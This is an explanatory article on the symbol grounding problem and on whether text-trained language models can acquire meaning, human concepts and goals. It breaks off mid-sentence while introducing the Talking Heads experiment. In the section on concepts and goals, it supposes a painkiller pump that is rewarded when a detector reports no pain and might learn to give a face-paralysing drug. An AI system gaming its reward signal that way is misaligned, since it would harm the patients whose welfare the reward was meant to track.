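# Symbol grounding and how learning systems acquire human concepts and goals

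## What the symbol grounding problem asks

The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols inside a system can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. A symbol is a token, such as a word, whose shape has no natural connection to what it stands for. The letters of "dog" do not resemble a dog, and French uses "chien" instead. Readers connect printed words to what they stand for, but a person's thought can be about a dog without anyone interpreting it. Grounding a system's symbols means connecting them to what they stand for in a way that belongs to the system itself and does not depend on an interpreter.

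The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He wrote in the context of hand-programmed artificial intelligence, but the question has come back with language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce more text. They write fluently about dogs, though some of them have only ever received text.

### Symbol systems

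Harnad challenged the theory that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. His definition of a symbol system has eight parts. The system has physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, whose shapes are arbitrary. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, govern how the tokens are manipulated. The rules operate on shape alone, combining and recombining tokens that are either atomic or strings of atoms. Finally, the whole system is semantically interpretable, meaning that someone can systematically assign meanings to its tokens and strings, and everything the system does will make sense under that assignment.

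A clerk who didn't know what numerals were could still learn to do long addition on paper by following rules. For example, when a "7" is above a "5", he writes a "2" underneath and a small "1" in the next column. If he follows the rules faithfully, his sums will be correct. An accountant can read them as dollars or as sheep, and either reading will fit every line, but that meaning comes entirely from the accountant.

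Many things behave as if they followed a rule without being symbol systems. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule appears nowhere inside it and has no parts that could recombine into other rules. Harnad adds in a footnote that, likewise, behaviour that looks purposeful to an observer may not be purposeful.

### The Chinese room

Ten years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) had attacked the claim that manipulating symbols could amount to understanding. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, even though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could make similar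 inferences about restaurants, and some researchers held that it literally understood the stories.

Searle imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first, and a third batch, with rules for which Chinese characters to hand back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and refer to the characters he returns as answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to an outside observer both sets of answers look equally good. But he knows what the English stories are about, whereas he produces the Chinese answers only by following rules about the characters' shapes.

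The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's reasoning to two premises and a conclusion. If running a suitable program were enough for understanding Chinese, any system that ran the program would come to understand Chinese. Searle could run it without coming to understand Chinese, so running the program is not enough.

Most critics attack Searle's inference that if the man does not understand Chinese, neither does the system. According to the "systems reply", the man is one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole room understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Several philosophers object that the memorised program might create a second, Chinese-speaking mind in the same head,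 which the English speaker cannot access. The debate has lasted more than four decades and relies heavily on intuition. The grounding problem can be studied without settling this dispute, because someone who believes that the room understands Chinese must still explain what connects its character for "hamburger" to hamburgers.

The "robot reply" proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see and handle things. Searle noted that this concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also thought the reply failed, because the man in the room could receive the camera's output as more Chinese characters, and hand out characters that move the robot's legs, without knowing either fact. Harnad accepts Searle's answer to the systems reply but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,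 has endorsed a version of the robot reply.

### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Harnad's problem differs from Searle's, though Harnad presented it as a descendant. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle's argument was about understanding, a notion he left unexplained, and applied to every kind of AI. Harnad asked how a symbol inside a system could have meaning of its own, whether or not the system understands anything. He thought only purely symbolic systems faced this problem, and he expected it to have a solution.

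Harnad's own example uses a dictionary and has two versions. In the first, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings, and looking those up leads to still more, which Harnad calls a merry-go-round. He considers this version difficult but not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from comparable material because they already had a first language and experience of the world to which they could connect the unknown signs.

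In the other version, the learner has no first language and must learn one from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that it was closer to the position of a purely symbolic model of the mind. In a footnote, he adds that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature and everything else that people can write down in symbols. Nobody could run that experiment in 1990, but training a language model now comes close to it.

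Defenders of the symbolic theory, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, had a standard response: symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way", for instance through cameras and other devices. Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. If each entry in the dictionary had such a connection, a learner would hardly need the definitions.

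### Harnad's proposal

Harnad began from what people can do. They discriminate things, manipulate them, identify them and describe them, and they produce and respond to descriptions. He left manipulation largely aside, on the assumption that the sensory part of the story would carry over to movement. The rest of his model assigns a different kind of representation to each capacity. (A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as such.)

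*Iconic representations* let a system tell things apart. The icon of a horse is an internal analogue of the shape that light from the horse casts on the retina. The system can judge whether two horses look alike without knowing what a horse is, by in effect laying one icon over the other and registering how much they differ.

Icons are not enough for naming because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from one angle may look more like a donkey than like the same horse seen from behind. *Categorical representations* solve this by discarding most of the icon and keeping only the invariant features, which reliably separate members of a category from the non-members the system could confuse them with. A few may be innate, but a system has to learn most of them, and Harnad proposed a neural network (simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength)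 as the mechanism. The network receives icons with feedback about their names and adjusts those strengths until it names confusable cases correctly.

At this stage "horse" is only a response that occurs reliably in the presence of horses. *Symbolic representations* appear when names combine into statements about membership in further categories, and here Harnad gives his best-known example. Take a learner who can identify horses by sight and can also identify stripes, but who has never seen a zebra. Someone tells the learner that a zebra is a horse with stripes:

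"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The learner stores this string and later sees a zebra. Its detectors for horses and stripes both respond, so both conditions in the string hold, and the learner can say "zebra" at first sight. The new word gets its grounding from the two old ones. A learner with only the dictionary could store the same string but couldn't use it to recognize a zebra.

Harnad claimed that, given a grounded stock of elementary names, composition alone could generate the rest of a natural language. "Zebra" fits this claim well because it can be composed from "horse" and "stripes", which both name things we can see. "Promise" and "debt" do not, and how far composition can account for such words is an empirical question. His later *Representations on Representation*, written as a dialogue with ChatGPT, still starts with learned sensorimotor categories and derives language from them,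 through gestures that became simpler and more arbitrary as people came to share them.

Searle's answer to the robot reply does not transfer easily to Harnad's hybrid model. His answer depends on the camera's output arriving as formal symbols, which a man could manipulate by shape. Harnad's model has no separate symbolic level to attach a camera to, and the features of the icons constrain how the system manipulates the names. A critic could still object that a digital computer would first turn the icons into numbers.

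Harnad proposed two tests for judging success. The system must meet the eight criteria for a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He conceded that passing both would not guarantee subjective meaning, the kind people feel, but thought it was as close as anyone could get.

### Five kinds of grounding

Later writers have used "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them.

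| Kind | What it connects a representation to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | the thing in the world that it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | perceiving and acting on the thing, through sensory and motor representations | "football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of kicking |
| Relational | other words or representations | "bachelor" and "unmarried male" |
| Communicative | what another speaker takes it to mean | two people checking that they have the same dog in mind |
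| Epistemic | a store of recorded knowledge | MYCIN, an early diagnostic program, searching its medical rules |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Relational grounding only links symbols to other symbols, which is the circularity Harnad wanted to escape. Communicative grounding presupposes that the speakers' own representations already have meaning, and a knowledge base consists of more representations whose meaning also needs explaining. They make the same objection to Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding, because it ties a word such as "horse" to an internal image, and something must still make that image about horses. In a critical reply, *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

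The charge against Harnad is only partly fair. He said himself that an icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and he relied on a causal chain running from the horse through the eye to the name. But the chain does not provide a standard of error. If a cow at dusk also triggers the horse detector, causation alone gives no reason to call that a mistake rather than say that the detector stands for both horses and cows seen at dusk. The feedback that trained the detector could supply such a standard, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account of reference depends on this kind of history of learning or selection.

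### How language models learn

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces such as "-ing" or punctuation marks. It encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors for the preceding text to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights of its connections, to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. After many billions of these adjustments, tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. This stage is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model further towards particular norms. Coelho Mollo and Millière name helpfulness,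 harmlessness and factual accuracy in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later blog post with the same title as their paper. One common form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgments to score the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A text-trained model is a language model pretrained only on text, while a multimodal model also learns from images, sound, video or robot data. Many current systems are multimodal, but text-trained models are a cleaner test of Harnad's claim. He exempted neural networks from the grounding problem as long as they were not meant to be symbol systems. But the networks in his model received icons of horses, whereas a text-trained model receives the word "horse" alongside other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the difficulty for vectors and call it the vector grounding problem. In the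 peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they argue that such models can still achieve reference.

### Concepts and goals

Many of the concepts that matter most to people concern other people. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what those people will do. A shopkeeper uses it when he expects a customer to come back for a forgotten umbrella. A system could have this ability, or a well-grounded concept of pain or welfare, without it affecting what the system pursues.

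A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, even as circumstances change. A system can have a goal without consciousness or beliefs. A thermostat has one in a minimal sense, since it can hold a room at 70 degrees through a cold night, but not if someone puts a lamp beside its sensor. A human-relevant goal concerns something people care about, such as someone's welfare, and may be kind or cruel. Reward, by contrast, is the signal that training pushes a learning system to increase.

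Suppose a network has learned from nurses' labels to recognise pain in patients' faces, and does so accurately even for patients who were not in its training data. It does well by Harnad's standard for naming, because it picks out the right cases by features that separate them from the wrong ones. If its output goes to a printer, the system only logs the readings, whether pain rises or falls. If the same output controls a pump that adjusts each patient's painkillers, the system works to reduce pain. Reversing the sign of the output to the pump would make the system work to increase pain. The detector is identical in all three systems, so it cannot be what gives two of them a goal.

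Suppose also that the pump learns its settings by trial and error, with a reward whenever the detector reports no pain. A painkiller and a drug that paralyses the face both raise the reward, so the reward alone does not determine which drug the pump will learn to give, or whether it ends up pursuing the patient's comfort or a blank expression.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar line when they write that grounded internal states are unlikely to be sufficient, by themselves, for agency or understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's representations are about the world but divide it up differently from human concepts, because they formed under different pressures. A grounded representation is therefore not yet a human concept, and a human concept is not yet a human-relevant goal. Three questions follow:

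1. How do learning systems connect symbols to perception, to action and to social concepts such as belief and desire?
2. Do models trained on text make such connections?
3. Does a system that has human concepts also come to have goals that concern what people care about?

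## Arguments over whether text alone can give words meaning

Thirty years after Harnad argued that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary alone, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar claim about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. As Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, reconstruct it, the argument runs roughly like this:

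1. A language model learns from linguistic form alone, that is, from the marks that make up its training text.
2. Meaning is the relation between linguistic expressions and what people intend to communicate with them.
3. Nothing can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller supported the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller argue that it does not intend to communicate what the castaways read into its messages.

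They also predicted that the octopus would be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut and would have no useful answer. This prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus might still mean nothing by its messages even if nobody detected it, but the argument for that now has to rest on its premises, since it can no longer rely on a visible failure.

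The premise about communicative intentions is a choice about how to define meaning. Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice distinguish *linguistic meaning*, which an expression keeps across contexts, from *speaker meaning*, what someone intends to convey on a particular occasion. "It's cold in here" is always about the temperature, but a guest may say it to get someone to shut a window. A system without intentions has no speaker meaning, but it might still learn linguistic meaning.

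The claim that nothing can learn meaning from form is more substantial, but doubtful, because form depends partly on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of "Veni, vidi, vici", where the order of the verbs follows the order of the events. Speakers also tend to put words for closely related things near each other. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought it far from obvious that text-trained models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

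### What a learner can recover from assertions

Bender and Koller also gave the example of a system that reads large amounts of computer code without ever running it and has to work out what the code does. One objection is that code often contains its own tests. A programmer might write `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which checks that x equals 3. Since programmers mostly write assertions that will pass, a reader could gradually infer what the symbols do. Ordinary language contains similar clues, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which shows that two descriptions refer to the same animal.

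Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such clues could take a perfect learner with unlimited data. In place of text, they gave the learner a better source of information, an oracle that always answers correctly when asked whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, the learner must settle on a representation for each expression. A separate procedure, with no access to the oracle, then uses two representations and a context to decide whether the expressions have the same value there.

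In symbols, ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ, μ(e) is the learner's representation of e, and δ is the comparison procedure. The learner *emulates* the language if, for every context and any two expressions that are valid in it,

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers "same".

Their positive result concerns languages that are *strongly transparent*, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple sums have this property, since "2+2" is worth 4 inside any longer sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first that does. If the order begins "1", "2", "3", "4", then for "2+2" the oracle returns no three times and then yes, and the learner stores position 4. It stores the same position for "3+1", so the comparison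 procedure correctly treats the two as equal. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the target expression itself.

This learner has sorted expressions into groups of equals, but it has not learned that any of them are about numbers. An oracle for a language about something else, with the same pattern of equalities, would have given it the same answers, just as an accountant could read the clerk's sums as dollars or sheep. Merrill and colleagues accept that an ungrounded system cannot have meaning if meaning consists of identifying things in the world. They asked whether such a system could at least imitate understanding.

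Their negative result uses a toy language with a symbol M, which stands for a secret whole number or for infinity. The learner has to compare the expression "n < M" with the expression "True", and the context supplies the value of n. Suppose it queries the oracle at n = 10, n = 500 and n = 2000, and the oracle reports a match each time. If M is infinite, the expressions match in every context. But if M is 2001, they differ from n = 2001 onwards. The learner gets identical answers in both cases and stores identical representations, so the comparison procedure will be wrong in one of them. Trying larger numbers doesn't help, because the learner has to stop at some point and M could always be one more than the largest number tried.

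The value of "n < M" depends on context, so the learner can't look it up once and store it. The learner has to infer a rule for all contexts from a finite sample. The values of variable names in code and pronouns in English also change with context. However, context-dependence alone does not make a language unlearnable. Merrill and colleagues note that a learner that knew M in advance could emulate the language, and that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for n up to a million. The impossibility arises only when there are infinitely many candidate languages, contexts have unlimited size and no error is allowed.

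A robot with cameras would face the same difficulty if it could observe only finitely many cases of "n < M" and could not see M itself. Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar result to hold because a word such as "that" can depend on surroundings that no text records. They leave open what would happen under a probabilistic standard, the kind that language models have to meet. The theorem shows that a system cannot always learn meaning from assertions, which falls well short of proving that it can never learn meaning from form alone.

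### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role, or how it relates to other internal states, rather than from what it refers to. Training on text could produce states with the right relations. A model's training data therefore can't show that the model lacks meanings. To find out, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

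The view is plausible for some words. Anyone who can infer "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and cold", and can also make the reverse inference, arguably knows everything about "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière concede this case but think it covers a small and special part of language, since logical words do not name things in the world.

A learner that knows only that "hot" means not cold and "cold" means not hot can't tell which is which. If it also learns that water becomes steam when hot and ice when cold, the two words can no longer be swapped. But the whole network of relations might still fit some other domain with the same structure. Defenders of the view that text alone is enough can answer that nothing else has a structure as rich and irregular as the one English describes, which is partly an empirical claim. Or they can say that reference is only one part of meaning,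 but this leaves Harnad's question open.

### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take almost the opposite approach. They draw on a philosophical tradition that explains what a word refers to by its history rather than by what its user knows. Someone who has heard only that Thales fell into a well can ask whether he really did, and the question is about Thales even if the story is false, because the name came down through a chain of earlier speakers. The strings that a language model learns from also have such histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" would refer to coconuts, because the octopus picked up the signal from people who used it for coconuts. An ant trail that happened to spell the word would not refer to anything,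 because it would have no such history.

The usual version of this theory also requires each new speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did. Someone who calls his tortoise Thales is not referring to the philosopher when he uses the name. It is unclear whether a language model has anything like this intention to follow earlier use. A photocopier can reproduce the word "coconut", and the copy still refers to coconuts, although no state inside the machine is about them. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good argument that a model's outputs can be about coconuts, but Harnad was asking about symbols inside the system.

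In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind computes over an inner language. He thinks it extends to language models only if one assumes that they also have an inner language, or that words get their meaning by corresponding to things. He rejects both assumptions and explains meaning by the norms that govern how people use words.

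Gubelmann is right that Harnad's original formulation, which concerned symbol systems, does not fit language models. But the appeal to norms leaves a similar problem. One norm for "it is raining" is to say it when it is raining, and we still need to explain how a system that has received only text could be following that norm rather than one about which sentences usually come next.

### Information and selection

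Coelho Mollo and Millière try to explain how a model's internal states could refer to things even though training only ever gives it text. Their argument has three premises:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and selection favoured the state because it carried it.
2. Text carries information about the world, so states that form through training on text can carry it too.
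3. Training can favour states because they carry that information.

If the premises hold, a text-trained model can have internal states that refer.

They take the conditions from theories of how brains represent things. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, but it represents fire only for something that uses it to find out about fires. Selection makes error possible. Hearts exist now because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. Pumping is therefore their function, and a heart that stops is failing at it. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges in the same sense, so they misrepresent the scene when an optical illusion sets them off where there is no edge. Similarly, a detector that selection favoured for finding horses makes an error when it responds to a cow at dusk.

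Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model is also connected to uranium through other people, but unlike a person, it has only connections of this kind.

The selection condition is harder to meet, since pretraining directly rewards predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is fine-tuning. If judges always pick the more truthful of two answers, internal states that track the facts will tend to produce the preferred answers, so training strengthens those states. Success then depends on how the world is. A model can meet this condition and still get things wrong, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood.

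Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pretraining should favour models that keep track of the situations a text describes. Suppose a character in a novel puts a key in her coat pocket. The next chapter might mention the key in hundreds of different wordings. A model that relied on memorised sequences would need to store each of them, while one that tracked where the key was could predict them all. Because there are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, tracking the situation requires storing less. They cite as support a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, whose internal activity follows the state of the board and affects its predictions. They make this claim only for limited domains, because games have fixed pieces and strict rules and most text does not.

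### Objections to the selection account

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and not why language models are so impressive. He finds it odd that it should be what makes a system's states about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate matters. Simple organisms have states that represent their surroundings, and a complicated system might do remarkable things without any such states. This answers Grindrod's point about performance, but it makes their case depend heavily on what fine-tuning selects for.

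The judges in their example reward answers that they *believe* to be true. If they all think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, fine-tuning will strengthen whatever leads the model to say so. Selection then seems to have favoured states that track the judges' beliefs, which usually match the facts but don't here. Pretraining has the same weakness, because a model does better by predicting a popular myth wherever authors repeat it. Othello transcripts avoid the problem because every recorded move obeys the rules.

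Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries about the exact content of a representation misguided, because they regard theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour, which don't need to settle every possible case. But they required selection mainly to explain what counts as an error. If nobody can say whether the model is wrong about the Wall or right about the judges, their account has not yet explained what would count as an error for this belief. It works better where the judges check answers against the world, for instance by running code or reading a thermometer.

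Other critics object to how much people contribute. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post, Wojciech Kryszak observes that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller for successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human decides what counts as success. The paper partly answers this by separating how a state comes to have meaning from whether it needs an interpreter afterwards. For example, a sniffer dog learns from its trainer's treats, but its state of alert concerns explosives whether or not the trainer is watching. Kryszak's comparison still shows that the account sets a low bar for reference, since a simple controller could meet its conditions too.

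Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a "swamp LLM", a variation on a philosophical story about a man who forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Someone sets the parameters of a new model at random and happens to get exactly those of a fully trained one. The two models would give the same answers to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the new model's states would refer to nothing, because they have no history, although even brief fine-tuning would begin to supply one. This view is consistent, but it implies that no test of what a model does, and no measurement of its present internal activity, could establish reference without facts about the model's history.

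"The Vector Grounding Problem" also concludes that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. CLIP connects words with images, but it is trained only to match pictures with captions. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. Training the model on those outcomes could add to its grounding.

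### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models profit from human contact with the world, but they call this circumventing the grounding problem and not solving it. They compare two routes by which a person in a situation h, with some background knowledge and a question, can arrive at claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable written sources and interprets them, which yields a set of propositions P_human(h). On the other route, the person prompts a language model and interprets its output, which yields P_AI(h). The model's answer is *sound* when

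P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when it contains nothing that an ideally placed reader could not have drawn from the sources. Anything beyond that is a hallucination. Under this definition a lucky guess is a hallucination even if it is true, and a sound answer can be false if the sources are wrong.

Their diagram also has an arrow directly from people to the world, which stands for experience. The model's route has no such arrow and goes from text that people wrote to text that people read. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model has no direct access to the world and that its apparent competence comes from human experience and practices.

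The formal framework supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. The human route used as the standard also passes through written sources, and the definition of soundness does not use the experience arrow. The framework also assigns propositions to the model's output only when a user interprets it, so it assumes from the start that the output has no meaning before then. The argument depends on the premise that grounding requires unmediated access. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's access is mediated, but they reject the premise, using people who have only read about uranium as a counterexample.

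### How many words need direct grounding

Harnad answers the uranium example by distinguishing direct grounding, which comes from a person's own experience of things, from indirect grounding, which comes from verbal descriptions. Someone can learn about uranium from a description because they already have direct grounding for words such as "metal" and "heavy", or for the simpler words that define those. A text-trained model has no directly grounded words. If all grounding were indirect, Harnad argues, the learner would only go from one meaningless symbol to another, as in the Chinese-Chinese dictionary. He therefore still holds that grounding requires sensorimotor capacity, the ability to recognise things and deal with them.

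A toy dictionary with six entries shows how far a few directly grounded words could go:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| hot | not cold |
| cold | not hot |
| water | what ice becomes when it is no longer cold |
| ice | what water becomes when it is cold |
| steam | what water becomes when it is hot |
| slush | ice and water together |

A learner that cannot connect any of these words to the world will go round in circles. But suppose that it can recognise heat and water. It can then work out "cold" from "hot", "ice" from "water" and "cold", and "steam" and "slush" from the words it now has. Two grounded words are enough for all six. One would be too few, because the dictionary contains two separate circles, hot–cold and water–ice, and the learner needs a way into each. "Cold" and "ice" would also work, as would any other pair with one word from each circle. Such a pair is a *minimal grounding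 set*. (The example takes words like "not" and "becomes" for granted.)

Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues carried out this analysis on real English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). They treated each dictionary as a network with a link from every defining word to the word it helps define. Then they repeatedly removed words that define nothing else, such as "steam" and "slush" here, until none were left. The remaining words, which they call the kernel, made up about 10% of the dictionary. The smallest sets that could define everything else were about 1% of the dictionary, or around 800 words out of 80,000. Each dictionary had a huge number of such sets. People learn the words in the kernel earlier than the rest and use them more often.

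This supports Harnad's old claim that a grounded stock of elementary names could generate the rest of the language, at least if a definition is enough to pass on a word's meaning. Often it is not enough. For example, not many people could recognise a saxophone by ear from its dictionary definition. The study shows that a learner must get the meanings of some words from something other than definitions, but not that this source must be sensory. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that training can provide it. Still, the study makes Harnad's requirement look easier to meet, because a machine might need direct experience of only several hundred kinds of thing.

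### Facts and definitions

Parts of this dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. All sides accept that a text-trained model has never encountered a coconut and that many of the people who wrote its training text have. Whether the model therefore refers to coconuts at second hand or only borrows other people's reference depends mostly on how one defines "grounding". Someone who follows Bender and Koller in defining meaning by communicative intentions could accept everything Coelho Mollo and Millière say about information and selection and still deny that the model's words mean anything. The swamp model is the clearest case, since the parties could know everything about how it was built and how it behaves and still disagree about what its states mean.

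Other disagreements are factual. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pretraining depends on models having internal states that track the world and influence what they write, in ordinary language as well as in board games. Their argument about fine-tuning depends on those states following the truth even when judges are mistaken. Researchers could test this by training models with judges who share a known false belief. Harnad's position suggests that a model without senses should lack some of what people know about colours, sounds and textures. If a text-trained model knew as much about colour as a sighted person can put into words, he could still say that it had never connected "red" to anything red, but it would be harder to identify which of its abilities suffered as a result.

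## Machines that learn words from perception and action

Harnad claimed that a few names learned from experience could support the rest of a language. This claim is specific enough to test by building a system that learns words, and he and the cognitive scientist Angelo Cangelosi did so in simulations. Other researchers built robots with cameras and arms, and later added language models to them. A working machine shows that its mechanism is enough for its task, but people may do the task differently. It also matters how much the designers built into the machine.

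### Toil and theft

In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad simulated a population of foragers living among mushrooms. Mushrooms with black spots are good to eat. Mushrooms with a dark stalk give off a toxin, and a forager should mark the place by digging, which blocks the toxin's effect. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should eat it, mark the place and return later, because more will grow there. The forager also has to learn to ignore three irrelevant features.

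Each forager is a small neural network. It receives the direction and features of the nearest mushroom and produces a movement, an action and a call (EAT, MARK or RETURN). The program then compares the action and the call with the correct ones and adjusts the network's connections. Cangelosi and Harnad call this way of learning *sensorimotor toil*. After a lifetime of 2,000 actions, the 20 most successful of the 100 foragers have five offspring each. The offspring start with slightly altered copies of their parents' initial connections, so they inherit nothing their parents learned.

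For 200 generations the foragers learned only to eat and mark. Cangelosi and Harnad then added a second stage of life, in which the foragers also had to learn when to return. "Toilers" went on learning from the mushrooms' features. "Thieves" no longer received the features and heard only another forager's calls, so they had to learn that EAT and MARK together mean RETURN. Cangelosi and Harnad call this *symbolic theft* because the thief gets a category that someone else worked for. The best thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best toilers. When equal numbers of both competed for places in the next generation, thieves took over the whole population in fewer than ten generations.

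Cangelosi and Harnad propose that this advantage is why language evolved, but their comparison favours the thieves. A toiler sees up to eight versions of the mushrooms worth returning to, because each of the three irrelevant features may be present or absent, while a thief hears the same two calls every time. The program also still corrected the thieves' mistakes, whereas a person told that a zebra is a horse with stripes needs no further training. Cangelosi and Harnad accept that only larger and more realistic models can show whether results from such a simple world apply to human language.

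They also measured how learning changed the networks internally, by treating the activity of each network's five internal units as a point in space. Before any learning, the average distance between the points for mushrooms that should be returned to and those that should only be eaten was 0.42. It was 1.01 after the foragers had learned to eat and mark, 1.10 in toilers that had also learned to return, and 1.25 in thieves. Learning a category from calls alone therefore separated it more from neighbouring categories than learning it from the mushrooms did. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, called *categorical perception*. After someone learns a category, its members seem more alike and non-members more different.

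### From words back to pictures

The thieves relied on another forager's calls throughout, so the number of mushrooms they returned to doesn't show whether they could have picked out the right ones by sight. In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this ability with pictures of shapes. Ten networks first learned to name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles that appeared on a simulated retina. They then learned, from names alone, that "circle" and "square" go with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". Finally, the networks received the pictures again without names.

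The networks produced the correct new word in 92% of trials, although they had never received either new word with a picture. Networks that had not first learned the four basic names were correct in 63%. Cangelosi and colleagues point out that the categories were fairly easy, because the networks already represented circles and squares as similar before they received either new word.

The same group also implemented Harnad's zebra example. *Symbol Grounding and the Symbolic Theft Hypothesis* (Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, 2002) describes networks that learned to name pictures of horses and stripes, and then learned from words alone that "horse" with "stripes" is "zebra". The networks could then name pictures of zebras that they had never seen. This confirms that a word learned only through other words can apply to things a system perceives, as long as the other words already do. It is weak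 evidence about how people do it, because the shape networks went through 1,000 rounds of training to learn "symmetric" and "asymmetric", while most people need to hear about zebras only once.

### Robots that invent their own words

All these networks learned from a trainer who already knew the right answers. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, argues that a real solution has to work without one. In the early 1970s, he notes, the robot Shakey could follow commands such as going to the next room and approaching the big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and written this into the program. Steels also rejects as solutions later robots that learned words from examples, because people chose the examples and supplied the language. He wanted robots to develop both the categories and the words on their own.

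An early attempt by his group was the Talking Heads experiment, in which agents with swivelling cameras described coloured shapes on a whiteboard to each other. People could join in over the internet by taking over one of the cameras. Steels explains the procedure using a later version, in which humanoid robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. A round goes like this:

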